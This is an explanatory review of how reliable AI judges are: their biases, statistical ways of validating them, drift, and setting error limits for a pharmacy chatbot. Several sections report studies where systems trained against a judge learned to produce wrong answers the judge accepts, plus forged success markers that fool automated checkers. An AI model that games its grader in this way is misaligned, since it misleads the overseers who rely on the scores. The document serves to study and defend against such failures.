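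Developers can cancel a position bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of comparisons, and a tie doesn't show which answer was better. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models might do better in normal use.

### Separating the judge's noise from the answers

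Exam boards use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, February 2026) uses it to separate the quality of a text from the behaviour of the judge that scores it. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 scored the same texts with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

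Their model gives each text a hidden quality θ, which stays the same across all four prompts. Each prompt has its own sensitivity α and its own thresholds β. The probability that a text gets a score of at least *k* is

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

A text with θ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of scoring 4 or more under a prompt with α = 2 and a threshold of 0 for a score of 4. If typing errors in the prompt raise that threshold to 0.5, the same text's chance drops to 50%.

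Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the fitted model. To calculate prompt consistency, they take the spread in quality among texts that got the same score, and see how much that spread changes from one prompt to another. They accept a variation of up to 10%. Their other measure is

marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty variance)

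and they require at least 0.7.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. When GPT-4o graded the relevance of news summaries, its variation was 5% and its reliability 0.92. For fluency, GPT-4o's variation was 6%, but GPT-4o-mini's was 60%. Judges of AI-generated images were much more sensitive to wording, with variation from 16% to 132%. In a follow-up on chatbot dialogues, more detailed instructions usually made the judges more consistent, and a five-point scale was more reliable than a three-point one.

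Neither prompt consistency nor marginal reliability is enough to approve a judge. If rewording the prompt lowered almost every score by one point, texts that shared a score before would still share one, so prompt consistency would look excellent even though far fewer texts would pass. Marginal reliability depends on which texts the judge grades. With the same uncertainty variance of 0.25, it is 0.8 when the quality estimates have a variance of 1, but 0.5 when the texts are more alike and the variance is 0.25.

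*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes that criticism of Choi and colleagues and demonstrates it with a related statistic, KR-20. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten facts, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. For the 180 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 graded in a usable format, KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed.

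Comparing the verdicts with the known answers showed that Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five lines might remove almost a third of the errors.

AI judges also have trouble with different texts than people do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small open models with eight people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The two groups' estimates of each summary's quality correlated at 0.37. The rank correlation was only 0.09 for how erratic the scores were after accounting for the summary's quality and each rater's strictness. The models were most erratic when rating consistency with the article, and people were most erratic when rating coherence. This fits Kohli's finding that human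 disagreement explains little about where AI judges fail.

### Length, formatting and other distractions

A selective assay responds only to its target substance. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges are selective in this way, using 12 features unrelated to quality. The tests used pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For seven of the features, a language model added the feature, such as length or confidence, to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. Other tests swapped the order of the answers or told the judge that 90% of people preferred the worse one. The table shows how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The last column is calculated from the published counts of verdicts that changed in each direction.

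| Judge | Longer | Better formatted | More confident | Claimed majority | All 12 features | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 66% | 41% | 35% | 44% | 35% | 69% → 48% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 41% | 22% | 18% | 22% | 22% | 76% → 65% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 31% | 14% | 10% | 9% | 12% | 84% → 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 11% | 22% | 6% | 20% | 10% | 84% → 82% |

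The last column matters because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, so many of its changes look like ordinary inconsistency on close calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained only 118, a clear sign of bias. The tests of racial and gender bias are harder to interpret because they added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer, and a judge could reasonably mark an answer down for an irrelevant opening.

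Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges, ten of which they class as frontier or open models of the April 2026 generation. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is consistent with the table, because Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, while Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the worse answer longer. A correlation near zero also doesn't prove good judgment, because if longer answers were better on some task, a good judge's verdicts would correlate with length.

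Judges can also favour their own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and three AI judges compared answers to questions that clinicians had asked at work, without knowing which tool had written each one. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. A model's own answers might deserve to win, so the specialists' ratings make this more convincing evidence of bias than a count of wins alone. Hiding which tool wrote an answer evidently doesn't prevent the bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work that links the bias to how familiar a text is to the judge. That would fit the finding by Goel and colleagues that judges overrate models similar to themselves.

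### Edits that should change the verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, from August 2026, applies its two-part test of validity to scientific claims. The judges had to decide whether a claim went further than its evidence.

Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve flood forecasts in one river basin. Changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" makes the claim broader, and deleting "may" makes it more certain. Either edit should change an AI judge's verdict, but changes to formatting, formality or clause order should not affect it.

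One family of models wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people then compared the original and edited versions, without knowing which was which, and decided whether the edit had made the claim go beyond the evidence. The researchers kept only edits whose effect a majority confirmed, so the correct verdicts did not depend on a blind spot shared by AI models.

Seven judges from other model families graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers chose each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. On average, 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits, but only 31.9% changed after edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. The judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example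 from "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

Most of these judges were small, cheap models, so larger ones may well do better. The result also depends on the cut-off, because a looser one would let more verdicts change after both kinds of edit. The test doesn't cover length, because the three people couldn't agree on whether padding a sentence changed its meaning. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", added a claim.

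The same paper explains why ordinary benchmarks can miss such failures. It trained simple predictors to guess which of two answers a benchmark labelled as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset | Labels reproduced from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
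| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

The paper's summary gives this range, 55% to 67%, for five public datasets, but one of them, HelpSteer2, has ratings of individual answers and no comparable figure. RewardBench's designers tried to prevent a length bias by keeping the better answers from being longer, but they overcorrected, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. On MT-Bench, people may have preferred longer or better-formatted answers. Whatever the reason, a judge that agrees with 85% of MT-Bench votes should be compared with a baseline of 67% rather than 50%.

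Teachers can run a small version of the paired-edit test. In July 2026, Lavinda (*Known Good, Known Bad*, 2026) gave the free version of ChatGPT a correct chemistry lab report and five altered copies. ChatGPT found three of the five errors when asked for a normal evaluation. It found the other two after being told in a follow-up message that a teaching assistant had seen a problem, but it got the corrected calculation wrong for one of them. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct report. Six conversations are too few to establish an error rate.

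### Judges beside human raters

Studies often measure how well a judge agrees with the median or majority of several human ratings, then compare that with how well two people agree. This favours the judge, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that its judges agreed with the human majority more than people agreed with one another, but this result doesn't show that the judges were better than a person.

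He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, make a fairer comparison by leaving out each human rater in turn and measuring how well that person agrees with the median of the others. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for three kinds of software work. The older judges are those that earlier studies found best for each task.

| Task | Raters with each other | One rater with the others' median | Older judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
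|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a note on a code change say what changed? | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 (GPT-4) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Does the note explain why? | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 (GPT-4) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Does a summary cover what the Java code does? | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Is the code readable? | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 (Mistral Large) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

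In the second row, GPT-4 seems to beat people by 0.75 to 0.69, but it falls slightly behind in the fair comparison. The 2026 models are no better overall than the older judges. That may be partly because He and colleagues reused prompts that the earlier studies had selected for working well with older models. Two systems that combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini did much better on readability (0.52 and 0.46), but neither was consistently better across tasks.

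Judges can also seem superhuman on the items that people dispute most, because selecting items on which certain people disagreed makes those people look unreliable and anyone else look good by comparison. On the code summaries where all three raters gave different scores, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the median far better than the raters agreed with each other. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and selected items on which the other two raters disagreed, that person had a similar advantage.

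In medicine, the AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which clinical tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. If there were no ties, the judges put about 73%, 63% and 40% of pairs in the same order as the specialists. Combining the judges didn't help, since their joint ranking averaged −0.07.

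The study of replies to hate speech is closer to safety grading. In one set of comparisons, OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other AI judges but only 0.11 with experts. A developer who had checked it only against other models would have greatly overestimated its agreement with experts.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an AI judge checked 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for faithful description. It called every response faithful, which matched the researchers' labels on 102 (97%) but missed the three unfaithful ones, so its agreement with the researchers was no better than chance (a kappa of zero). Three cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but a judge that missed less than 37% of unfaithful responses would have had under a 5% chance of missing all three.

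### Can a judge take an annotator's place?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it does about as well as the person, or better, in at least half of these comparisons. In the paper's experiments, models such as GPT-4o sometimes passed.

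The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is rarely possible in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It draws a random sample of items and a fixed number of human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the judge's. Repeating this many times shows how much the swap changes agreement among the labels. The judge passes if the swap lowers agreement by no more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough.

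In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and AI models assessed 24 papers on microbes and cancer. Counting GPT-5 as one more expert did not change the group's level of agreement, while counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as one lowered it significantly.

An AI judge can easily pass as another annotator when the annotators hardly agree. In He and colleagues' data on readable code, agreement between two people averaged an alpha of 0.18, and agreement between Mistral Large and a person was 0.11. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so Mistral Large looked much like another rater. But neither Mistral Large nor a single human rater would be a good reference.

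A judge can also be as accurate as one annotator but less accurate than a group. If three people each mislabel 20% of items independently, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. A judge that also errs on 20% could fairly replace one of them, but replacing all three would almost double the error rate.

### One model for quality and bias

AISI's *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a statistical framework for assessing automated graders, which it calls autograders. Instead of testing for each bias separately, researchers fit one model to all the grades. The model predicts a grade from properties of the answer, such as its length and which AI wrote it, and from properties of the grader, such as whether it is a person or an AI. A simplified version for choosing between answers A and B is

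log-odds of choosing A = quality difference + (*h* + *j*) × length difference + *s*

where the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. Here *h* is the effect of length on human graders, *j* is the extra effect on the AI judge, and *s* is the judge's preference for its own answers. Human graders have a *j* and an *s* of zero. Suppose *j* is 0.3 for every 100 words. If people are evenly split between two answers and A is 100 words longer, the judge will choose A about 57% of the time.

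The framework in *Skewed Score* is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect and shows when there is too little data to tell a bias from chance. It can also pool information across graders and items. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how to apply the method but don't measure the bias of any real judge. Comparing the judge with human graders also requires human grades, and the model will treat any bias that people and the judge share as quality.

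A similar model can help people decide which verdicts to review. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) separates the effects of the item, the judge and the conditions, such as the order of the answers, and uses them to estimate how risky each of a panel's verdicts is. On Chatbot Arena, the panel disagreed with the human label on 34% of all items but on only 20% of the half with the lowest estimated risk. On MMLU, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the figures were 23% and 6%. The method needs no labels, but a reviewer who checked only the riskier half would still miss the errors in the other half.

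### Where newer judges have improved

Norman and colleagues' results show a large improvement on some tasks and hardly any on others.

| Judge | Released | Agreement with MT-Bench votes | Agreement with JudgeBench labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
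| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

JudgeBench's labels record which answer is correct, so a judge that can solve more of the problems can also grade more of them. The MT-Bench votes are preferences, and people agree with each other on them only about 80% of the time, so a better judge has little room to score higher. MT-Bench can therefore no longer distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one, and its flat scores don't prove that judges stopped getting better. A team choosing a judge for mathematics or code would learn much more from JudgeBench.

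A judge's rank on one benchmark can be a misleading guide to how it will do on another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, ahead of GPT-5.4, but close to last on JudgeBench, where it agreed with only 66.4% of the labels. A task such as grading medical advice mixes facts with judgments about what a patient needs, so neither benchmark can replace a calibration set labelled by clinicians.

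## Keeping an AI judge valid as models and tasks change

A hospital that tests an AI judge on answers labelled by clinicians learns how often the judge was wrong about those answers. These error rates can go out of date for three reasons. Developers may select or train a system to score well with the judge, which favours the mistakes the judge accepts. The systems and the questions may change, and the company that supplies the judge may update or withdraw it.

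### Picking one answer out of many

Developers often have a system write several answers to a question and submit one that a judge accepts. More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer is right, but they also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the outcome.

Let *p* be the share of the system's answers to one question that are right, with *a* and *r* again standing for the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates. On each attempt, the chance of a right answer that the judge accepts is *c* = *p*(1 − *r*), and the chance of any answer that it accepts is *s* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*a*. If the system writes *n* answers and submits a random one of those that the judge accepts, then

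chance of submitting a right answer = (*c*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer, and it rises with *n*. The share of accepted answers that are right, *c*/*s*, doesn't change with *n*. Extra attempts therefore don't make an accepted answer to a single question less trustworthy, but they do make accepted answers less trustworthy over a set of questions, because the judge eventually accepts a wrong answer to many of the questions the system can't solve.

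In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, the system is right half the time on 500 and never right on the other 500. The judge accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones.

| Answers per question | Right answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | Wrong share | Questions with no accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 15 | 6% | 735 |
| 4 | 462 | 48 | 9% | 490 |
| 16 | 490 | 148 | 23% | 362 |
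| 64 | 490 | 373 | 43% | 137 |
| 256 | 490 | 507 | 51% | 3 |

The judge's error rate is 2% in every row. But with 64 attempts at a question the system can't solve, there is a 73% chance that the judge accepts at least one. Beyond 16 attempts, almost every additional answer submitted is wrong. The formula assumes that attempts at the same question are independent, so a system that keeps repeating one wrong answer would get fewer wrong answers accepted.

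*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics answers that an automatic checker had accepted. Human experts judged 28% of these answers wrong when it took one or two attempts to get an accepted answer, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two AI judges marked only 24% and 13% of that last group wrong.

A checker that makes many errors can lose most of the benefit of extra attempts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions. With a perfect checker, the chosen answer was right for 77% of the questions. This fell to 53% when 10% of the verdicts were wrong, and to 29% when 30% were wrong. Choosing without a checker, or with one that looked only at the answer's format, gave about 21%.

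In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. The programs it chose passed hidden tests 29% of the time, versus 27% for single attempts, but the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

### Training a system against its judge

Training can teach a system to make more of the mistakes that a judge accepts, whereas selection can only choose among the mistakes it already makes. Zhou trained a Qwen3 model on school mathematics and rewarded it for answers that the model itself judged correct. Zhou also told the model to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the share of answers it judged correct had risen from 72% to 94%, but its true accuracy was still about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded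 answers that matched the answer key, the judge's pass rate wasn't inflated and accuracy rose by about three points.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairings of a small system with a judge. The judges' false acceptance rates started between 16% and 56% and ended between 47% and 99%. The table gives some results from both studies.

| Trained system | Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Study |
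|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, used in the training | 65% | 91% | Zhou |
| Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B, not used in it | 48% | 57% | Zhou |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B, not used in it | 57% | 77% | Zhou |
| Qwen3 4B | Three judges from different families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% | Zhou |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | Wang |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | Wang |
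| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | Wang |

Correcting the pass rate with error rates measured before the training can still give a badly wrong estimate. Before the training, Zhou's judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. Putting those rates and the new pass rate of 93.8% into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated accuracy of (0.938 − 0.651)/(0.964 − 0.651) = 92%, when the system's actual accuracy was 20%.

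The wrong answers in these studies looked like ordinary work. Wang's strongest judge accepted one in which every step was right until the final sum, which gave 31 instead of 41. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool. All the models in both experiments are small, so the exact rates don't apply to the leading models of late 2026.

The more accurate a system is, the less a judge can overstate its accuracy. If the system is right 84% of the time, the judge can't overstate its accuracy by more than 16 points, and Zhou measured a gap of about nine in one such case. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, where systems make more errors and people most want help with checking.

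Stronger judges can also be misled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained two kinds of judge to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, one that reasoned before giving a score and one that didn't. The two kinds performed similarly on a fixed test set but had very different effects when used to train other systems. Systems trained with judges that didn't reason got rising scores from those judges and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Systems trained with reasoning judges also scored well with gpt-oss-120b, but only because they had learned to mislead it. Their outputs misled GPT-4.1 too, which ranked one of them, a small Llama model, above several much stronger models at creative writing, so a developer who used GPT-4.1 to check the improvement would have wrongly confirmed it.

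Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was grading. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, its false acceptance rate on the trained system's answers was 72%. Making it write its answer down first cut the rate to about 1%, even though it could see the system's answer throughout. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that a program can compare. On the coding problems, it helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

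### Why a panel keeps its shared errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel's errors overlap heavily. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when somebody searches for answers that such a panel likes. Their analysis treats each judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, an error that all the judges share, and an error of the judge's own. If the errors are independent of each other and *J* is the number of judges, then

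variance of the average score's error = variance of the shared error + (variance of a judge's own error)/*J*

If the shared error has a variance of 0.4 and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.6, a single judge has an error variance of 1 and the average of five judges has an error variance of 0.52. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.4.

The shared error moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change how much the panel's judges disagree. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a test result or an expert's label, can reveal it.

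Searching through more answers makes the shared error more harmful, because an answer that all the judges overrate is likely to win. If the errors are roughly normal, the panel overrates the winner of *K* answers by an average of at most √(2*V* ln *K*), where *V* is the variance of the average score's error. For the panel of five, this limit is 1.7 points with 16 answers and 2.7 with 1,000. Even an unlimited number of judges would lower the limit for 1,000 answers only to 2.4.

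A panel of judges can still do better than a single judge. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The full panel picked a correct answer about three percentage points more often than the average single judge, and it overstated the quality of the answer it chose less. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. But the system that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so there was little room for any method to do well.

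When a single stronger judge serves as the outside evidence, its random errors look like errors that the whole panel shares. Two outside checks with unrelated errors can separate the judge's random errors from the panel's shared ones. Such pairs may be hard to find for open-ended questions. On those questions, the two outside judges that Afrin and Shihab tried had a correlation of −0.21 with each other.

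### Newer systems and unfamiliar questions

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody tailors answers to it. For *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models as judges, using three methods for each. A judge saw a right and a wrong answer to an olympiad-style mathematics problem, both from the same system, and had to pick the right one. The older systems that supplied the training answers solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

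All nine judges trained on older systems' answers were less accurate on newer systems' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that drop may be because better systems make subtler mistakes. A fairer comparison is between a judge trained on old answers and one trained on new answers, with both grading the same new answers. The judge trained on new answers was more accurate in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older systems' answers, it was between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better, so replacing an old judge with a retrained one usually sacrifices little accuracy on older answers.

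Training an existing judge further on new answers recovered much of the benefit of starting again and took less compute. A judge trained only on new answers was just 0 to 3.3 points better on those answers than the updated judge.

Singh and colleagues found that in 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions absent from their training than on new answers to familiar questions. The largest gap was 10.2 points. A developer who tests a judge on its training questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new questions, even if the answers are new. The researchers trained small models from 2024 and 2025 specifically for judging, so a large general model might lose less accuracy.

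Progress in AI can also remove evidence that a judge relies on. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

### When the judge itself changes

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its judge wrongly accepts 10% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. The judge passes 86.5% of the outputs. The supplier then releases a new version of the judge that wrongly accepts 5% and wrongly rejects 10%. It passes 81.5% of the same outputs. On a chart of monthly pass rates, the system will seem to have become five points worse.

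To avoid this confusion, a team can have both versions judge the same stored outputs before it switches. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 outputs, experts need to label only those 60 to find out which version is more accurate, because the versions are either both right or both wrong on each of the others. If the new version is right on 40 of the 60, it makes 20 fewer errors than the old one, so its error rate is two percentage points lower. As with discrepant analysis, the team still can't calculate either version's error rate, because both may be wrong on some of the other 940.

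If the supplier has already withdrawn the old version, its saved verdicts can take its place, provided the team also kept the outputs it judged. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, recommends recording which versions of the data, model, prompt and tools produced each result, so that people can tell which results a later change might affect. A team that needs the same judge for years can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where no supplier can change it.

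A newer model isn't always a better judge, as He and colleagues found on software tasks.

### Assays and fixed rules under pressure

Chemists seldom face this problem, because a safinamide tablet absorbs ultraviolet light the same way every time a laboratory measures it. But the people who make a product can adapt to a test. In the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, suppliers watered down milk and added melamine, a toxic chemical rich in nitrogen, because the usual test for protein measured nitrogen. Training an AI system against a judge can have a similar result even if no one intends to cheat.

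A fixed rule, such as a search for a certain phrase, changes only when somebody edits it, and anyone can read it, but it can be very easy to fool. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, studied software that attacks a computer system to find its weaknesses and then has to decide whether the attack worked. Much of its evidence comes from the target's own responses, where somebody could plant false signs of success. A planted marker fooled a simple rule in every case. It fooled the worst of the five AI judges in 20% of cases, and it never fooled three of them.

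Those judges could also be fooled. When Fujiyama and Shamim searched for misleading text separately for each case, they fooled each of four judges on eight or nine of 12 cases. Passing cases between a rule and an AI judge did not help, because it raised the rate of false confirmations to 99%.

The source of the evidence mattered more than the type of checker. Nine of the software's 15 automatic checks were open to forgery, and all nine relied on something that an attacker could write or control. The other six used evidence such as a secret value that the attacker couldn't know. The success rate of forgeries fell from 97% to zero when the decisive evidence was moved to a channel that the attacker couldn't write to. This protection fails if the target computer is hostile. For the same reason, an AI judge that grades an agent's work is harder to mislead if it sees records that the agent can't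 alter.

### Setting the limits first

A team should qualify a judge for one stated use, as a laboratory does with an assay, and set limits on its errors before seeing any results. For example, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) allowed a judge to reject at most 5% of correct solutions to university competition problems. The researchers used 100 correct solutions to choose how many rejecting votes to require, so that the judge would meet this limit with 90% confidence, and then tested that threshold on different problems.

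The first method asked an AI judge 16 times whether a whole solution was wrong. At least two of the 100 correct solutions had received all 16 votes against them, so even a unanimous vote wasn't strong enough evidence to reject a solution. The method therefore rejected nothing and missed all 58 faulty solutions in the test. The second method had a model propose specific errors and then voted 16 times on each one. Under the same limit on wrongly rejecting correct solutions, it caught 45 of the 58 faulty solutions and rejected two of 50 correct ones.

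Requiring a minimum level of agreement between judges is less useful than setting a limit on their errors. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, tested three AI judges on explanations that AI systems gave for investment decisions, where the results may not be known for years. They decided in advance to publish a ranking only if the judges' average agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, was at least 0.4. The judges reached 0.72. But they had also planted 50 correct but very short explanations, and the judges scored these 2.8 points lower than ordinary ones on a five-point scale. Judges that share a preference for long answers will agree with one another, so the preference showed up in the scores for the planted explanations and not in the agreement figure.

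The team should also keep the test items away from anyone who tunes the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that came to fit the ten labelled cases used to tune it but did not match experts' opinions more generally.

### When a judge should pass a case to a person

A judge that is unsure about a case can abstain and escalate it to a stronger judge or a person. Jaehun Jung and colleagues published a method in 2025 that attaches a statistical guarantee to the cases the judge does decide.

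The method needs a calibration set with human labels and a measure of the judge's confidence, such as how often it gives the same verdict when it imitates different human annotators. Suppose a team wants the judge to agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it decides. The team starts with a very strict confidence threshold and looks only at the calibration items that meet it. If 200 items meet it and the judge disagrees with people on at most 12, the team can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below 10%. The team then relaxes the threshold step by step until the test fails, and uses the last threshold that passed. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one would invalidate the guarantee.

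The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble a random sample from the same source as the calibration set. Training against the judge breaks that assumption, because the system can learn to make mistakes the judge is confident about. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the people who supplied the labels, who may be wrong. Zhang adds that such a guarantee applies to a group of cases, not to any particular one. A patient whose case the judge decided with high confidence may still be among the 10%.

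A team should report the share of cases its AI judge decides along with the judge's error rates, because a judge can avoid all mistakes by escalating every case, which saves no work.

### What a qualified judge costs

A pharmacy chain's chatbot might answer 20,000 questions about medicines a month, with serious mistakes in about 4% of the answers, or 800. If a pharmacist's review costs $5 per answer, reviewing them all would cost $100,000 a month.

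The chain requires a judge to accept fewer than 10% of faulty answers and reject fewer than 10% of sound ones. To test this, the chain needs 200 labelled answers of each kind. Pharmacists would have to label about 5,000 random answers to find 200 faulty ones, which would cost $25,000. Instead, they collect known mistakes and write realistic new ones, and a second pharmacist confirms each. At $15 for a faulty answer and $5 for a sound one, the set costs $4,000. The judge qualifies if it makes at most 12 errors on each half. A judge that would accept 10% of all faulty answers has a 3% chance of passing the faulty half, while one that would accept 5% has about an 80% chance. The chain will therefore sometimes turn down a good judge, though a larger set would make that less likely.

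Suppose that a qualified judge then handles a month's answers as follows.

| | Passed | Flagged | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 40 | 680 | 80 | 800 |
| Sound answers | 17,472 | 768 | 960 | 19,200 |
| Total | 17,512 | 1,448 | 1,040 | 20,000 |

Pharmacists review all 2,488 flagged and escalated answers, which costs $12,440. They also audit a random 300 of the answers that passed, for $1,500. The chain hides 100 known-bad and 100 known-good controls among the judge's cases and replaces 20 of the bad ones each month, for $300. The judge costs $202, at one cent per verdict. The total is about $14,400 a month, and 40 faulty answers still get through.

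The audit is a small part of the cost, but it may be the most important check. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot to pass the judge's checks, and the judge then accepts half of the faulty answers instead of 5%. Reviewers will find 400 faulty answers a month instead of 760, and the bill will fall, so the chatbot will seem to have improved. The hidden controls may not expose the problem, because they contain the old kinds of mistake. But 400 of the 17,872 passed answers, or 2.2%, will be faulty, so an audit of 300 should find six or seven. If the chain investigates whenever an audit finds three or more, it has a 96% chance of noticing the problem. In a normal month, the chance of a false alarm is 3%.

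Controls are better than the audit at detecting a change in the judge. Suppose an update raises the false acceptance rate from 5% to 15% for every kind of fault. The audit would have about a one in three chance of finding three faulty answers, while the judge would probably accept about 15 of the 100 bad controls instead of the usual five. An alarm set at 11 accepted controls would go off 90% of the time after this update, and about 1% of the time if nothing had changed. A chain that used only one of these checks would be poorly protected against one of the two problems.

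The pharmacists should receive the audited answers mixed in with the flagged ones, without the judge's verdicts, because they may look less carefully at answers they know have passed. Even if they find no faults in 300 audited answers, the zero-failure bound shows only that fewer than about 1% of the passed answers are faulty, which could still mean 175 faulty answers a month.

### When to validate again

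Monthly checks can warn of a problem but are too small to show that a changed judge still meets its limits. Which tests to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| New version of the judge, new prompt or new settings | Repeat the full test and have both versions judge the same stored outputs |
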